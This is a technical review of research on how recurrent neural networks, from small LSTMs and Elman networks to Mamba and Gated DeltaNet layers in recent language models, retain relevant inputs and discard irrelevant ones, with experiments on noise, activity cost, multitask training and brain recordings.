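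Training rewards this kind of erasure if the network reuses the same slot for different brackets. Suppose a slot stores +1 for curly and −1 for square. If the +1 from a closed curly bracket is still there when the network adds a new square one, the slot contains 0 and the new bracket's type is lost from it. That causes an error at the next closing bracket, which gradient descent can reduce by lowering the forget gate when a bracket closes. A network with a separate slot for every bracket in the string would not make this error, so training would not reward it for erasing closed brackets.

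In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found both protected and unprotected storage in one network, which had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia text. In their harder test sentences, a second noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". When they set each unit to zero in turn, only two units consistently reduced accuracy in the hardest conditions to about chance. Without the unit for singular subjects, accuracy on sentences like this one fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Without the unit for plural subjects, accuracy on the reverse case ("the boys near the car") fell from 92.0% to 48.0%.

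The gates of these two units behave much as the arithmetic requires. When the subject arrives, the forget gate clears the old content, and the input gate opens if the noun has the number that the unit stores. From then until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the second noun has little effect. The exception is the word just after the subject, when the input gate closes only partly. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. Another unit, which tracks whether the current word is inside an embedded phrase, connects strongly to the two number units and may help time their gates.

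The rest of the network also stored the subject's number, but without this protection. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear readout on the other cell values at the subject and applied it to later words. It worked for several steps, but its answers reversed around the second noun, because these units had overwritten the subject's number with the number of "cars". They store the number of the latest noun, even when the verb depends on an earlier one.

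### How do different histories end in the same state?

An Elman network has no gates, but it can still be selective, because its Jacobian can shrink differences in some directions while preserving them in others. For example, if a state consists of two numbers, and each step multiplies the first by 0.99 and the second by 0.5, then after ten steps about 90% of any difference in the first number is left, but only about 0.1% of a difference in the second. Two histories whose states differed only in the second number now have nearly identical states. In larger networks, the preserved directions can form a curved surface called a slow manifold. Nearby states move quickly towards it and then slowly along it.

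Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained ungated networks of 256 units to report which of two noisy sine waves, separated by a delay, had the higher frequency. The first wave's frequency is therefore relevant, while its noise and phase (where in its cycle the wave starts) are irrelevant. Frequencies ranged from 1 to 5, and the networks were right more than 95% of the time when the two frequencies differed by more than 1.

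During the delay, the states moved onto a low-dimensional surface and moved around it in slowly widening circles. By the end of the delay, higher frequencies had smaller circles. This simple relation was absent when the delay began, so the network organised the information after the wave had ended.

Ichikawa and Kaneko found that waves with the same frequency and different phases ended up at different points on a circle of the same size. The phase no longer affected what the network used for the comparison, but a probe might still be able to read it from the position on the circle. This evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the dynamics discard the phase.

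The network doesn't remember the frequency forever either. When Ichikawa and Kaneko extended the delay, the states for all frequencies eventually converged on one repeating cycle, which erased the memory. This took about a dozen times as long as the first wave and the normal delay together. Convergence took longer as training improved accuracy, so training slowed the loss of the relevant information. Adding noise during training strengthened the contraction onto the surface.

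In these examples, states merge as a network reads a sequence. During training, gradient descent can also actively merge the states of equivalent histories, rather than just failing to keep them apart. In van Rossem and Saxe's main experiment, a network of 100 units learned to tell even from odd on all strings of up to ten symbols. At first it developed a separate state for every string. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite number remained, and the network then gave correct answers even on strings of 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states led to the same outputs for any inputs that followed.

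One explanation is that nearby states produce similar outputs. Suppose two input histories require the same output and lead to nearby states, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Moving the other state closer to that one moves its output towards the correct answer. Merging the states can therefore be the fastest way to reduce the loss, even if the loss contains no penalty for keeping extra information.

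In this theory, states merge only with small enough starting weights, enough training data and long enough histories. Many equivalent pairs in the experiment never merged. The final network had far more than the two states it needed, so a probe could still have distinguished some histories whose differences didn't matter to the task.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, saw a similar reduction after their networks had apparently finished learning. They trained simple recurrent networks on seven small languages, such as all strings without three a's in a row. Accuracy on held-out strings reached 100% within one or two passes through the training data. Over up to about 20 more passes, the number of distinguishable states tended to fall for six of the seven languages, with some sharp rises along the way. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that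 the weights keep growing and push the units towards the extreme values of tanh, where slightly different states become nearly identical.

### Why do networks lose relevant inputs too?

A relevant input gets protection only if the error caused by losing it reaches the step at which the network read it. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard limit on this signal, which follows from the product of Jacobians:

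```
‖∂L_t/∂h_{t-k}‖ ≤ ‖∂L_t/∂h_t‖ · ‖J_t‖ · ‖J_{t-1}‖ · ... · ‖J_{t-k+1}‖
```

The norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If every norm is at most 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the signal remains after 50 steps. This is the vanishing gradient problem. The activation function contributes to it because its slope is at most 1 for tanh and at most 1/4 for σ.

A network can retain information even when the gradient vanishes. One example is a single unit with no input and the update h → tanh(2h). Any positive starting value moves towards 0.957 and any negative one towards −0.957. These two values are attractors, and the unit can store one bit forever by staying at one of them. But near either attractor, each step shrinks a small change to about 17% of its size, so after ten steps less than a ten-millionth of it is left. *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for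 Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (2019) notes, citing earlier work, that the contraction that weakens gradients is also necessary for storing information reliably. In this unit, the contraction protects the stored bit from small disturbances but leaves almost no error signal for learning what to store.

Pascanu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a long stream of symbols that has an A or a B near the beginning and another A or B in the middle. At the end, the network must say which of the four possible orders occurred. With ordinary gradient descent, their simple recurrent networks couldn't learn the task on sequences longer than 20 steps. They then limited very large gradients and added a loss term that discouraged the error signal from shrinking or growing as it travelled back through the sequence. With these changes, the networks succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200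 steps, so the 20-step limit was due to the training method rather than a lack of memory.

The extra term makes the network more sensitive to old relevant inputs, but usually also to the irrelevant inputs around them. Pascanu and colleagues therefore expect errors to rise at first, until the network learns to ignore the irrelevant inputs. Ordinary gradient descent may never get through this stage, because it follows immediate reductions in the loss.

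LSTMs reduce the problem but do not remove it, as Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, showed with a simple memorisation task. An LSTM reads a sequence of fixed length and must then name the token in the middle. Every other token is irrelevant to the answer, so one relevant input has to survive among many useless ones. The vocabulary has 10,000 words, so the answer takes only about 13 bits. Liu and colleagues trained LSTMs on several kinds of sequences and always tested them on random sequences of the 100 rarest words. For LSTMs with 50 units, these were the longest sequences they could handle:

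| Training sequences | Longest length with accurate recall | Lag of the middle token |
|---|---|---|
| Words drawn uniformly at random | 10 | 4 |
| Real text with its words shuffled | 20 | 9 |
| Real text cut into chunks of 5 or 10 words, with the chunks shuffled | 40 | 19 |
| Real text cut into chunks of 50 words, with the chunks shuffled | 60 | 29 |
| Real text | 160 | 79 |

With 100 units and real text, the LSTM recalled the middle token perfectly even from sequences of 300 tokens, at a lag of 149. With uniformly random words, it did no better than guessing on sequences of 20 tokens. Increasing its size to 800 units made no difference, so the failure was not due to having too few units.

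Liu and colleagues also examined how the successful 100-unit LSTM recalled the middle token. A linear model predicted the number of tokens read so far from the cell vector, explaining 99.8% of the variance. Two individual units each explained more than 90%. Their activity rose steadily until the middle token and then dropped to nearly zero. This fits a strategy in which the LSTM counts to the middle, stores that token and then protects it with a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0. The LSTM has to learn both to count and to protect the token before it can recall it reliably.

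The vanishing gradient accounts for part of the difficulty. If the gates start half open, about 6% of the middle token's trace remains at the end of a 10-token sequence, but only 0.2% remains at the end of a 20-token one. Yet the LSTMs trained on shuffled text succeeded at length 20, over the same distance. Liu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM trained on uniformly random words never learns which token to remember, because only exact recall reduces its loss. With real text, partial solutions such as favouring frequent words also reduce the loss, and these may lead gradient descent towards the full solution.

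Their training curves support this. Accuracy on ordinary text rose well before accuracy on the rare-word test, so the LSTM first learned to use patterns in the language. Around the 35th pass through the data, accuracy on ordinary text dipped from 100% to about 95%, and soon afterwards the two curves began to move together, as they would if the LSTM had switched to remembering the token itself. Liu and colleagues still consider it an open question why language data helps.

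## When do networks discard irrelevant inputs, and when do they keep them?

Training does not push a network to keep irrelevant inputs, and often does not push it to erase them either, so what happens to them depends on other conditions. Those that researchers have varied include noise in the state, a penalty on activity, the size of the starting weights and the number of tasks one network has to learn.

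### Information about the past and about the future

A probe for a single lag can't show whether a whole state holds more than it needs. For that, Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019), in *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, compare three amounts of mutual information, where Z is the state:

```
past information         I(Z; past)        between the state and the inputs read so far
future information       I(Z; future)      between the state and the inputs still to come
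predictive information   I(past; future)   between the inputs so far and those to come
```

The network computes its state from the past alone, so the future information can't exceed either of the other two.

For example, suppose we know the pattern of opening and closing in the string traced earlier, `{ [ { } ] [`, but not the bracket types. The four opening brackets have independent types, so a state that records everything has four bits of past information. It has only two bits of future information, because only the two brackets that are still open help to predict later symbols. A state that holds just the list of open brackets has two bits of past information and two bits of future information.

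The information bottleneck is a rule for choosing between such states. It picks the state that minimises

```
I(Z; past) − β · I(Z; future)
```

where β sets how much a bit about the future is worth. A bit about an open bracket costs 1 and earns β, so it is worth keeping whenever β is above 1. A bit about a closed pair costs 1 and earns nothing.

With continuous inputs the choice is more gradual, because a state can hold a number more or less precisely. Suppose the state holds one number about the past, all variables are Gaussian, and a share u of that number's variance is unrelated to the future. The best possible future information, in bits, is then:

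```
I(Z; future) = I(Z; past) − ½ log2( 1 − u + u · 2^(2 · I(Z; past)) )
```

For u = 0.1 this gives:

| Past information | Future information | Past information of no use for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 bits | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 bits | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| 5 bits | 1.65 | 3.35 |

However precisely the state stores the number, it never holds more than 1.66 bits of information about the future. Precision beyond the third bit adds almost none. The frontier is the curve showing the most information about the future a state can hold for a given amount of information about the past. A state below the frontier holds more about the past than its predictions require.

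### A task with a known optimum

To see how close trained networks come to the frontier, Dong and colleagues needed a task for which they could calculate it. They used the position of a particle on a spring, slowed by friction and pushed about by random forces. In an earlier experiment with the same stimulus, nerve cells in the salamander retina had come close to the optimum. With the constants that Dong and colleagues chose, each position depends on the two before it:

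```
x_{t+1} ≈ 1.67 x_t − 0.69 x_{t-1} + random push
```

A forecast needs only the last two positions, so all older ones are irrelevant.

The networks were simple recurrent networks, GRUs or LSTMs, each with 32 units. A state of exact real numbers could hold unlimited information, so Dong and colleagues added random noise of a chosen strength to every unit before the output layer read it. The noise did not enter the next state. They trained one group of networks without noise and added it only when measuring the networks' information. For the other group, they also added noise during training. The measurements covered 18 positions before the chosen step and 18 after it.

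The networks trained with noise came close to the frontier, while those trained without it fell well short because much of the information they held about the past was useless for prediction. At the same noise level, the networks trained with noise held more information about both the past and the future than the others did, so noise did not simply make them forget more. Noise limits how much of the state the output layer can use, and training under that limit favours states in which the useful quantities vary widely enough to stand out.

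This makes the comparison slightly unfair to the ordinary networks, which were not trained to make useful quantities stand out against noise. The experiment measures what information survives noise, but because the noise never entered the recurrent path, a noise-trained network may still carry faint traces of old positions that a probe could read from its noise-free state.

Changing the training objective to telling real futures from false ones gave similar frontiers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the information in the state without bringing it closer to the optimum. LSTMs were less efficient than simple recurrent networks, perhaps because they were harder to optimise.

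Dong and colleagues also trained networks on drawings recorded as pen strokes. With only 100 drawings of sheep, the networks' information about the future stopped increasing once they held about 5.8 bits about the past, and networks with less noise began to overfit sooner. In a second set of drawings, covering 11 kinds of object, noise improved predictions of new drawings when there were 100 training examples of each kind. With 5,000 examples of each, noise no longer helped, but the networks could still lose much of their information about the past without noticeably worse predictions. Useless information about the past therefore does most harm when training data are scarce.

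Networks can also lose irrelevant information without any noise in their state. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to choose actions in partly observable environments. They measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which is the probability of each possible situation given everything observed so far. During training, this information rose for variables that mattered to the best actions and fell for variables that didn't. But the histories came from the agent's own behaviour, which changes as the agent learns. If a better agent meets situations in which the irrelevant variables vary less, the mutual information can fall even if the network filters nothing.

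### Always irrelevant, or irrelevant for now

The most systematic experiment is by Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, who varied noise and the cost of activity together. Their networks had to predict whether a combination of colour and shape would bring a reward. The rule was an exclusive or (XOR): for example, a blue square and a green diamond bring a reward, while a blue diamond and a green square do not. Each trial has four periods of half a second:

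| Period | Visible | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | no stimulus | nothing |
| Colour | colour | nothing yet |
| Shape | colour, shape and its width | colour and shape |
| Reward | no stimulus | the answer |

The shape's width (thick or thin) never affects the reward, so it is permanently irrelevant. The colour is only temporarily irrelevant, and the network can ignore it during the colour period because it stays visible during the next period.

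The outer bracket in a nested string is different. The network doesn't need it while reading the inner brackets, but has to keep it because the bracket is still relevant and won't appear in the input again.

Each network had 50 units. For every unit there are two numbers, a sub-threshold activity x and a firing rate r, which is zero whenever x is negative:

```
τ dx/dt = −x + W r + input + b + σ · noise        τ = 50 milliseconds
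r       = max(x, 0)
loss    = error in the reward period + (λ/2) · (sum of r² over all units and times)
```

Here σ is the noise level and λ is the strength of the penalty on activity, which represents the energy a brain uses for firing. This noise enters the state and carries over to later steps, unlike the noise in Dong and colleagues' networks. Stroud and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the 25 combinations of five σ values and five λ values. They trained linear probes on the firing rates to read colour at the end of the colour period and width at the end of the shape period.

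Accuracy on the task was high for nearly all combinations and dropped below 95% only where noise and cost were both high. What the probes could read varied much more:

| Noise | Activity cost | Colour before it is needed | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | easy to read | easy to read |
| High | Low | easy to read | hard to read |
| Low | High | easy to read | hard to read |
| Medium | Medium | hard to read, but above chance | hard to read |

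Width was easy to read only when both noise and cost were low. Networks suppressed early colour only when both were above their lowest levels. Width was no easier to read than early colour in any of the 25 combinations of noise and cost. One reason is that a network can permanently remove width by weakening the connections that bring it in. It needs the colour connections half a second later, so it must block their effect without losing them.

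The starting weights also affected what the network retained. When Stroud and colleagues set the input connections to zero before training, decoding accuracy for width stayed close to chance throughout. When they started with large random connections, every feature was as easy to decode as possible from the outset, and gradient descent did not change this.

In all these measurements, the width was still on the screen when the probe read the state, so the results show more about whether a network takes in an irrelevant input than about how long it keeps one. After the stimuli disappeared, the states for the different combinations gathered in two regions, one for each answer, even in the networks with low noise and low cost. Information about closed brackets faded from Sennhauser and Berwick's network in a similar way.

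### Why do noise and cost have this effect?

Stroud and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model that has one relevant and one permanently irrelevant stimulus. A simple version of the argument describes the firing rates as a sum:

```
r = average + a R + b Q + σ · noise        a and b are each +½ or −½
```

The vector R is the change in firing rates when the relevant stimulus switches from one value to the other, and Q is the same for the irrelevant stimulus. With θ for the angle between them and N for the number of units, the two quantities that training cares about are:

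```
separation² = (|R|² / σ²) · [ 1 − cos²θ · |Q|² / (|Q|² + 4σ²) ]

mean of |r|² = |average|² + |R|²/4 + |Q|²/4 + Nσ²
```

The separation measures how well the best linear readout distinguishes the two relevant values. The second line is the activity that the loss penalises. Increasing Q never improves the separation and always adds to the activity.

If R and Q are perpendicular, the irrelevant stimulus does not reduce accuracy, and only the activity penalty drives training to remove it. If they overlap, the loss of accuracy depends on the noise. For example, when R and Q have length 2 and are 60 degrees apart, the readout with σ = 0.1 is almost always correct with or without the irrelevant stimulus, so the error gives almost no signal for removing it. With σ = 1, the readout is correct 82.5% of the time, and removing Q raises this to 84.1%.

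Making Q perpendicular to R would improve accuracy as much as removing Q. Stroud and colleagues therefore expected noise mainly to reduce the overlap between the two, and a penalty on activity mainly to weaken the irrelevant signal. Their trained networks confirmed both predictions. The relevant signal should grow with noise up to a point, then shrink once a stronger signal would require too much activity.

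Noise may produce some of its effect on width by masking irrelevant signals rather than removing them. A probe reads noisy firing rates, so a signal of unchanged strength becomes harder to read as the noise increases. Early colour stayed readable in the networks with high noise and low cost, which shows that training can strengthen a signal enough to overcome masking. Switching the noise off after training and probing the same networks again could separate masking from removal.

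Noise can also determine which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, study linear networks that must output a running sum of their input in which older values count for less. Without noise, many sets of weights give exactly the same output. With noise, training favours the directions of the state that are least noisy. When the weights start small, the weights that write to and read from a direction with noise variance s grow at the rate

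```
growth = √( s²/(16γ²) + 1/(c + γ)² ) − s/(4γ) − κ
```

where γ is the rate at which units leak, c is the rate at which old inputs should lose weight, and κ is a penalty on large input and output weights. With γ and c both 1, the rate is 0.5 − κ for a direction with almost no noise and 0.12 − κ for one with s = 4. If κ is 0.2, the first direction grows and the second shrinks to nothing. If every direction is that noisy, the network learns nothing at all. Vastola and Rajan penalise weights and Stroud and colleagues penalise activity, but the failure resembles the corner of the grid where noise and cost were both too high.

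### Colour below the firing threshold

The networks with medium noise and medium cost had to keep their colour connections and yet avoid responding to colour too early. Stroud and colleagues found the mechanism in networks of only two units. Both colours pushed the sub-threshold activity below zero, so neither unit fired. The numbers here are made up to show how this works for one unit:

| | Blue | Green |
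|---|---|---|
| x in the colour period | −1 | −3 |
| Firing rate | 0 | 0 |
| x after the shape adds 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Firing rate | 3 | 1 |

During the colour period, a probe of the firing rates cannot decode the colour, but a probe of x could separate the colours perfectly. Networks of 50 units used the same method to varying degrees. Across the grid, probes read the early colour less well when a larger share of the colour inputs were negative (correlation −0.9). A probe may fail because it reads the wrong part of the state, as with an LSTM whose output gate is closed.

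Stroud and colleagues call this state "activity-silent", but it would make a poor memory. If no unit fires, the term W r in the update is zero and the units stop influencing one another. Each x then follows its own input, with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. If the colour disappeared, the difference between blue and green would shrink to about 1/22,000 of its original size within half a second. A silent network can represent the colour without firing only because the colour is still on the screen, so it could not remember an earlier open bracket this way.

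### Does the brain discard irrelevant inputs?

Stroud and colleagues compared their networks with recordings from 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that watched the same stimuli. The recordings began with the first session, so they show how the activity changed with learning. Between the first and second halves of the sessions, the XOR of colour and shape became easier to decode, while width became harder to decode, as did colour during the colour period. The networks with medium noise and medium cost changed most like the monkeys' neurons. The neurons' firing rates also fell with learning, and by the later sessions they no longer rose significantly when the colour appeared.

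These recordings are stronger evidence for the pattern than for the mechanism. The electrodes recorded only spikes, so they could not detect colour information in sub-threshold activity. A monkey that has seen thick and thin shapes for weeks may also respond less to them just because they are familiar. The journal eLife called the analysis in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* valuable but judged the evidence for the same mechanism in prefrontal cortex incomplete.

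*Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023) discusses contradictory analyses of recordings from monkeys that had to attend to one feature of a stimulus and ignore another. In 2013, Mante and colleagues found that the ignored feature was largely uncompressed in the frontal eye field. Flesch and colleagues analysed the same data in 2022 and concluded that the brain compresses it. Whether an irrelevant input counts as discarded can therefore depend on how the recordings are analysed.

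### Networks that need several features

A feature can also be irrelevant to the current task but relevant to another task the same network performs. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) studied this case in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, using N-back tasks. The network receives six images of objects, one after another, and must output whether each matches the image N steps earlier in location, identity or category, depending on the task. N ranges from 1 to 3, which gives nine tasks. A pretrained vision network turned each image into a vector, and a recurrent network (a simple RNN, a GRU or an LSTM) received these vectors along with a label for the current task.

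Lei and colleagues trained some networks on one task with one feature, others on all three features for one value of N, and others on all nine tasks. They then trained linear probes on the recurrent states. All networks kept the feature relevant to the current task. Networks trained on a single feature generally lost much of the other two. Networks trained on all three also kept the irrelevant features, which the probes decoded with more than 85% accuracy.

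The networks received the task label with every image, so they never had to keep a feature in case the question changed. They could have filtered out irrelevant features, but the filter would have had to change with the label. A network that only ever needs location can permanently weaken its connections for category. Width and early colour differed in the same way. Training more readily suppresses an input that the network never needs than one it needs at other times or in other tasks.

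The 85% figure needs a baseline. Each probe separated one value of a feature from all the others. If the images were evenly divided among a feature's values and the probe's examples were not rebalanced, always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time for four locations and 87.5% of the time for eight identities. The main measurement also came from the first step of each trial, while the first image was still present. Lei and colleagues found the same pattern at later steps, although the relevant features were then more distinct than the irrelevant ones.

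Gated networks (GRUs and LSTMs) kept irrelevant features just as simple recurrent networks did, but they stored them differently for each task. A location probe that Lei and colleagues trained during one task failed during others in the gated networks but worked across tasks in simple recurrent networks.

### Memory organised by lag

An N-back network has to keep several images apart while new ones arrive. Lei and colleagues considered three ways of doing this. Each image could stay in a fixed slot, as in a row of numbered boxes. Images could instead move through a series of subspaces, which are sets of directions in the state, according to how long ago the network read them. Or every image could have its own series. The second option looks like this for images A to D:

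| Step | Subspace for lag 0 | Subspace for lag 1 | Subspace for lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | |
| 2 | B | A | |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 4 | D | C | B |

In a 2-back task the network compares the contents of the first and last columns. After step 3 it no longer needs A.

The experiment supported this option. A probe trained on the newest image at one step worked almost equally well on the newest image at any other step, so the network first stores every image in the same subspace. The same probe decoded an image poorly one or more steps after it appeared, which rules out fixed slots. Lei and colleagues then looked for the rotation that maps the probes for one lag (the number of steps since an image appeared) onto those for the next. The rotation from lag 0 to lag 1 was the same for A, B and C, but it differed from the rotation between lags 1 and 2.

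A delay line is the simplest memory that sorts inputs by lag. Sorting by lag suits N-back tasks, which always require recall at a fixed lag, and probes trained for one lag at a time. Sorting this way is less useful for the bracket task.

The sorting was mostly rigid, but in networks trained on several features, a stored image partly returned to its original form when the network had to compare it with a new one. At that step, a probe trained when the image first appeared worked better again. Lei and colleagues tested only N-back tasks and short sequences, so networks may organise their memory differently on other tasks or longer sequences.

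### Properties that only look irrelevant

A property that isn't part of the correct answer can still help a network find that answer. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) trained networks to name one intact object, such as a digit or a piece of clothing, among scrambled fragments of others. The networks processed each image in four steps, with feedback from later layers to earlier ones. The object's location, size and orientation don't indicate its category, so one might expect the networks to discard them.

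Instead, these properties became easier to decode. Averaged over properties and layers, probe accuracy rose from 65.2% at the first step to 84.9% at the fourth (chance is 50%). Over the same steps, the feedback removed clutter from the image. Thorat and colleagues replaced the feedback with feedback from an image in which the object was somewhere else, and this reduced accuracy more than a random change of the same size. The networks used the object's location to filter out parts of the image. Location is therefore relevant to the computation even though it is irrelevant to the label, so a probe study that sorts properties only by their relevance to the label would misclassify it.

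The required output also affects which inputs are kept. Shao, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory*, scanned people who had to either remember the exact angle of a pattern or sort it into one of two categories. When the sorting rule changed between blocks of trials, one frontal region held more information about the exact angle in the sorting task than in the memory task, even though the sorting task only required people to report a category.

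Recurrent networks that output only a choice showed the opposite pattern to the human data, while networks that also had to output the angle matched it. As expected, the second kind kept the angle, because the extra output made it relevant, but they also learned in fewer training steps and failed less often. With a single fixed rule, both kinds of network held more information about the category itself. A network that always applies the same rule can convert the angle into a category early, but Shao and colleagues argue that changing rules make it useful to preserve the original stimulus.

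### Which conditions favour discarding?

The experiments differ in their tasks and measures, but they agree on the direction of most effects:

| Condition | Irrelevant inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the state during training | take up less of the usable state | Dong and colleagues; Stroud and colleagues |
| A cost on activity | weaken | Stroud and colleagues |
| The input is useless in everything the network does | weaken most | Stroud and colleagues; Lei and colleagues |
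| Low noise and cheap activity | stay readable, at least while present | Stroud and colleagues |
| Strong input connections before training | stay readable | Stroud and colleagues |
| The input matters in another task | stay readable | Lei and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for noise and activity cost, because Stroud and colleagues changed only those two settings and used ten networks for each combination. The evidence is less complete for the number of tasks. Lei and colleagues' loss contained no activity cost, so training put little pressure on their networks to filter anything. A modest activity cost might remove the irrelevant features even from a network trained on all nine tasks.

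Neither study measured how fast an irrelevant input fades. To test this directly, one could train the 20-unit LSTM on the bracket language with several levels of noise in h and c, then switch the noise off and compare the error curves for open and closed brackets. If noise makes the network erase closed brackets, and doesn't just mask them, their error should rise more steeply with lag in the networks trained with more noise.

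A second version could vary the number of tasks. Some strings would start with a marker, which means that the network will be asked at the end for the type of the most recently closed pair. In strings without the marker, the types of closed pairs would still be irrelevant, but Lei and colleagues' results suggest that they would stay readable for longer than in a network that never gets the question. The probes should be trained only after the network has finished learning, because its representations can drift while learning continues. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed in simple, mostly non-recurrent networks that even inputs a network has learned to suppress can cause this drift.

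## What do today's recurrent language models keep and lose?

Most of the networks described so far have from a few to several hundred units. Current recurrent language models carry hundreds of thousands or millions of numbers from one token to the next. Many are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. In Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, two recent open-weight families, three out of four layers are recurrent, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026). Nemotron and Falcon-H1 use Mamba-2 for the recurrent part.

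An attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token in the KV cache. In the Qwen3.5 models, this cache outgrows the fixed-size recurrent state at 768 tokens. Replacing attention with recurrence therefore saves the most memory on long texts, but those are also the texts from which a fixed-size state can lose the most information.

### One gate for writing and erasing

In a Mamba layer, a single positive number, Δ, controls both how much of the old state survives a step and how much of the new token enters. The layer computes Δ from the current token. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one state entry, the result is an ordinary recurrent gate g:

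```
z   = w · x_t + b
Δ_t = log(1 + e^z)
g_t = 1 − e^(−Δ_t) = σ(z)
h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t
```

| Δ | Weight of the old state | Weight of the new token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The larger Δ is, the more the model erases its state and the more strongly it writes in the new token. Δ should therefore be small for a filler word such as "um", so that the model keeps its state and ignores the word, and large for the first token of an unrelated document.

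An LSTM has separate forget and input gates, so it can add a value without erasing anything. Mamba ties the two together, though not completely, because the layer also computes the write vector B from the token, and each state entry has its own decay rate a. In one entry, the trace that token s has left by step t is

```
trace = Δ_s B_s x_s · e^(−a (Δ_{s+1} + Δ_{s+2} + ... + Δ_t))
```

The model fixes the first part when it reads the token. Each later token then shrinks the exponential by an amount that depends on that token's gate. A thousand tokens with Δ = 0.0001 erase as much as a single token with Δ = 0.1.

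Gu and Dao start training Mamba with typical gate values between 0.001 and 0.1. In an entry with a = 1, a trace halves in about 690 tokens when the gate value is 0.001 and in about 7 when it is 0.1. An untrained Mamba is therefore a very different baseline from Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, whose cell lost about half of its content at every step.

An LSTM gate receives both the current input and the previous output vector, which contains some information about the context. A Mamba gate receives only its layer's vector for the current token. In the first layer, this vector represents little more than the token itself, but in higher layers it also contains information about earlier text, which the lower layers have mixed in.

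Decay shrinks everything in a state entry at once. As *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) points out, it can't remove only the value stored under one particular key. Linear-attention layers, a closely related kind of recurrent layer, often address this with the delta rule. Their state is a matrix S that returns a stored value when multiplied by the matching key. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, combines the delta rule with a decay factor α:

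```
S_t = α_t S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ
```

If α and β are both 1 and the key k has length 1, the new value v replaces whatever the state stored under k and leaves the values under keys perpendicular to k unchanged. Processing a closing bracket requires this kind of selective erasure.

### How does a token's influence fade with distance?

The trace formula implies that age matters in Mamba, but not how much. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved a general limit for layers whose decay multipliers all lie between 0 and 1. They measure influence by how much a small change in input x_s changes the later output y_t:

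```
|∂y_t/∂x_s| = O(e^(−κ (t − s)))        κ grows like log(1/A_max)
```

A_max is the largest multiplier in any entry at any step. The influence of a token therefore falls at least exponentially with distance, but the fall can be slow. If we take κ to be exactly log(1/A_max), a multiplier of 0.9999 still leaves 99% of the influence after 100 tokens. So the theorem alone doesn't show that Mamba forgets quickly. Wang and colleagues also measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes. The logarithm of the influence fell linearly with distance, both before and throughout training, so the decay isn't just learned from text.

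The effect shows up in recall tests. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in a long document and asked models to retrieve it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever the statement was, while Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) also reports better recall of recent items than of those in the middle of a sequence, even when the relations to recall are random.

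Recent noise can also obscure older content. In another test, networks read 1,024-pixel images one pixel at a time and classified them. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels, about one row of the image, cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, where chance is 10%. Noise in the first 32 pixels cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start than from noise at the end.

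A probe may still detect a trace of an input that is too weak to affect the output much, so we can't tell from these measurements when an input disappears from the state. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues fix one channel's multiplier at 1, so that the channel never decays, and another's at 0. This improved recall of distant tokens.

### Rebuilding text from a frozen state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole texts from a model's state to find out what kinds of words it loses. A frozen Mamba model processed a passage, and a second Mamba, the decoder, tried to reconstruct the passage from the first model's final state. The decoder began as a copy of the same pretrained model, and they trained it on 200,000 texts, with a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens.

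They scored the overlap between the original and the reconstruction, where 100 is perfect. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the scores were:

| Passage length | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 98.6 |
| 128 tokens | 85.0 |
| 256 tokens | 66.6 |

The score at length 4 is weak evidence of what the recurrent state keeps, because the decoder also received the buffers from each Mamba layer's short convolution. Each buffer holds the layer's last four inputs, so the decoder had almost direct access to all four tokens.

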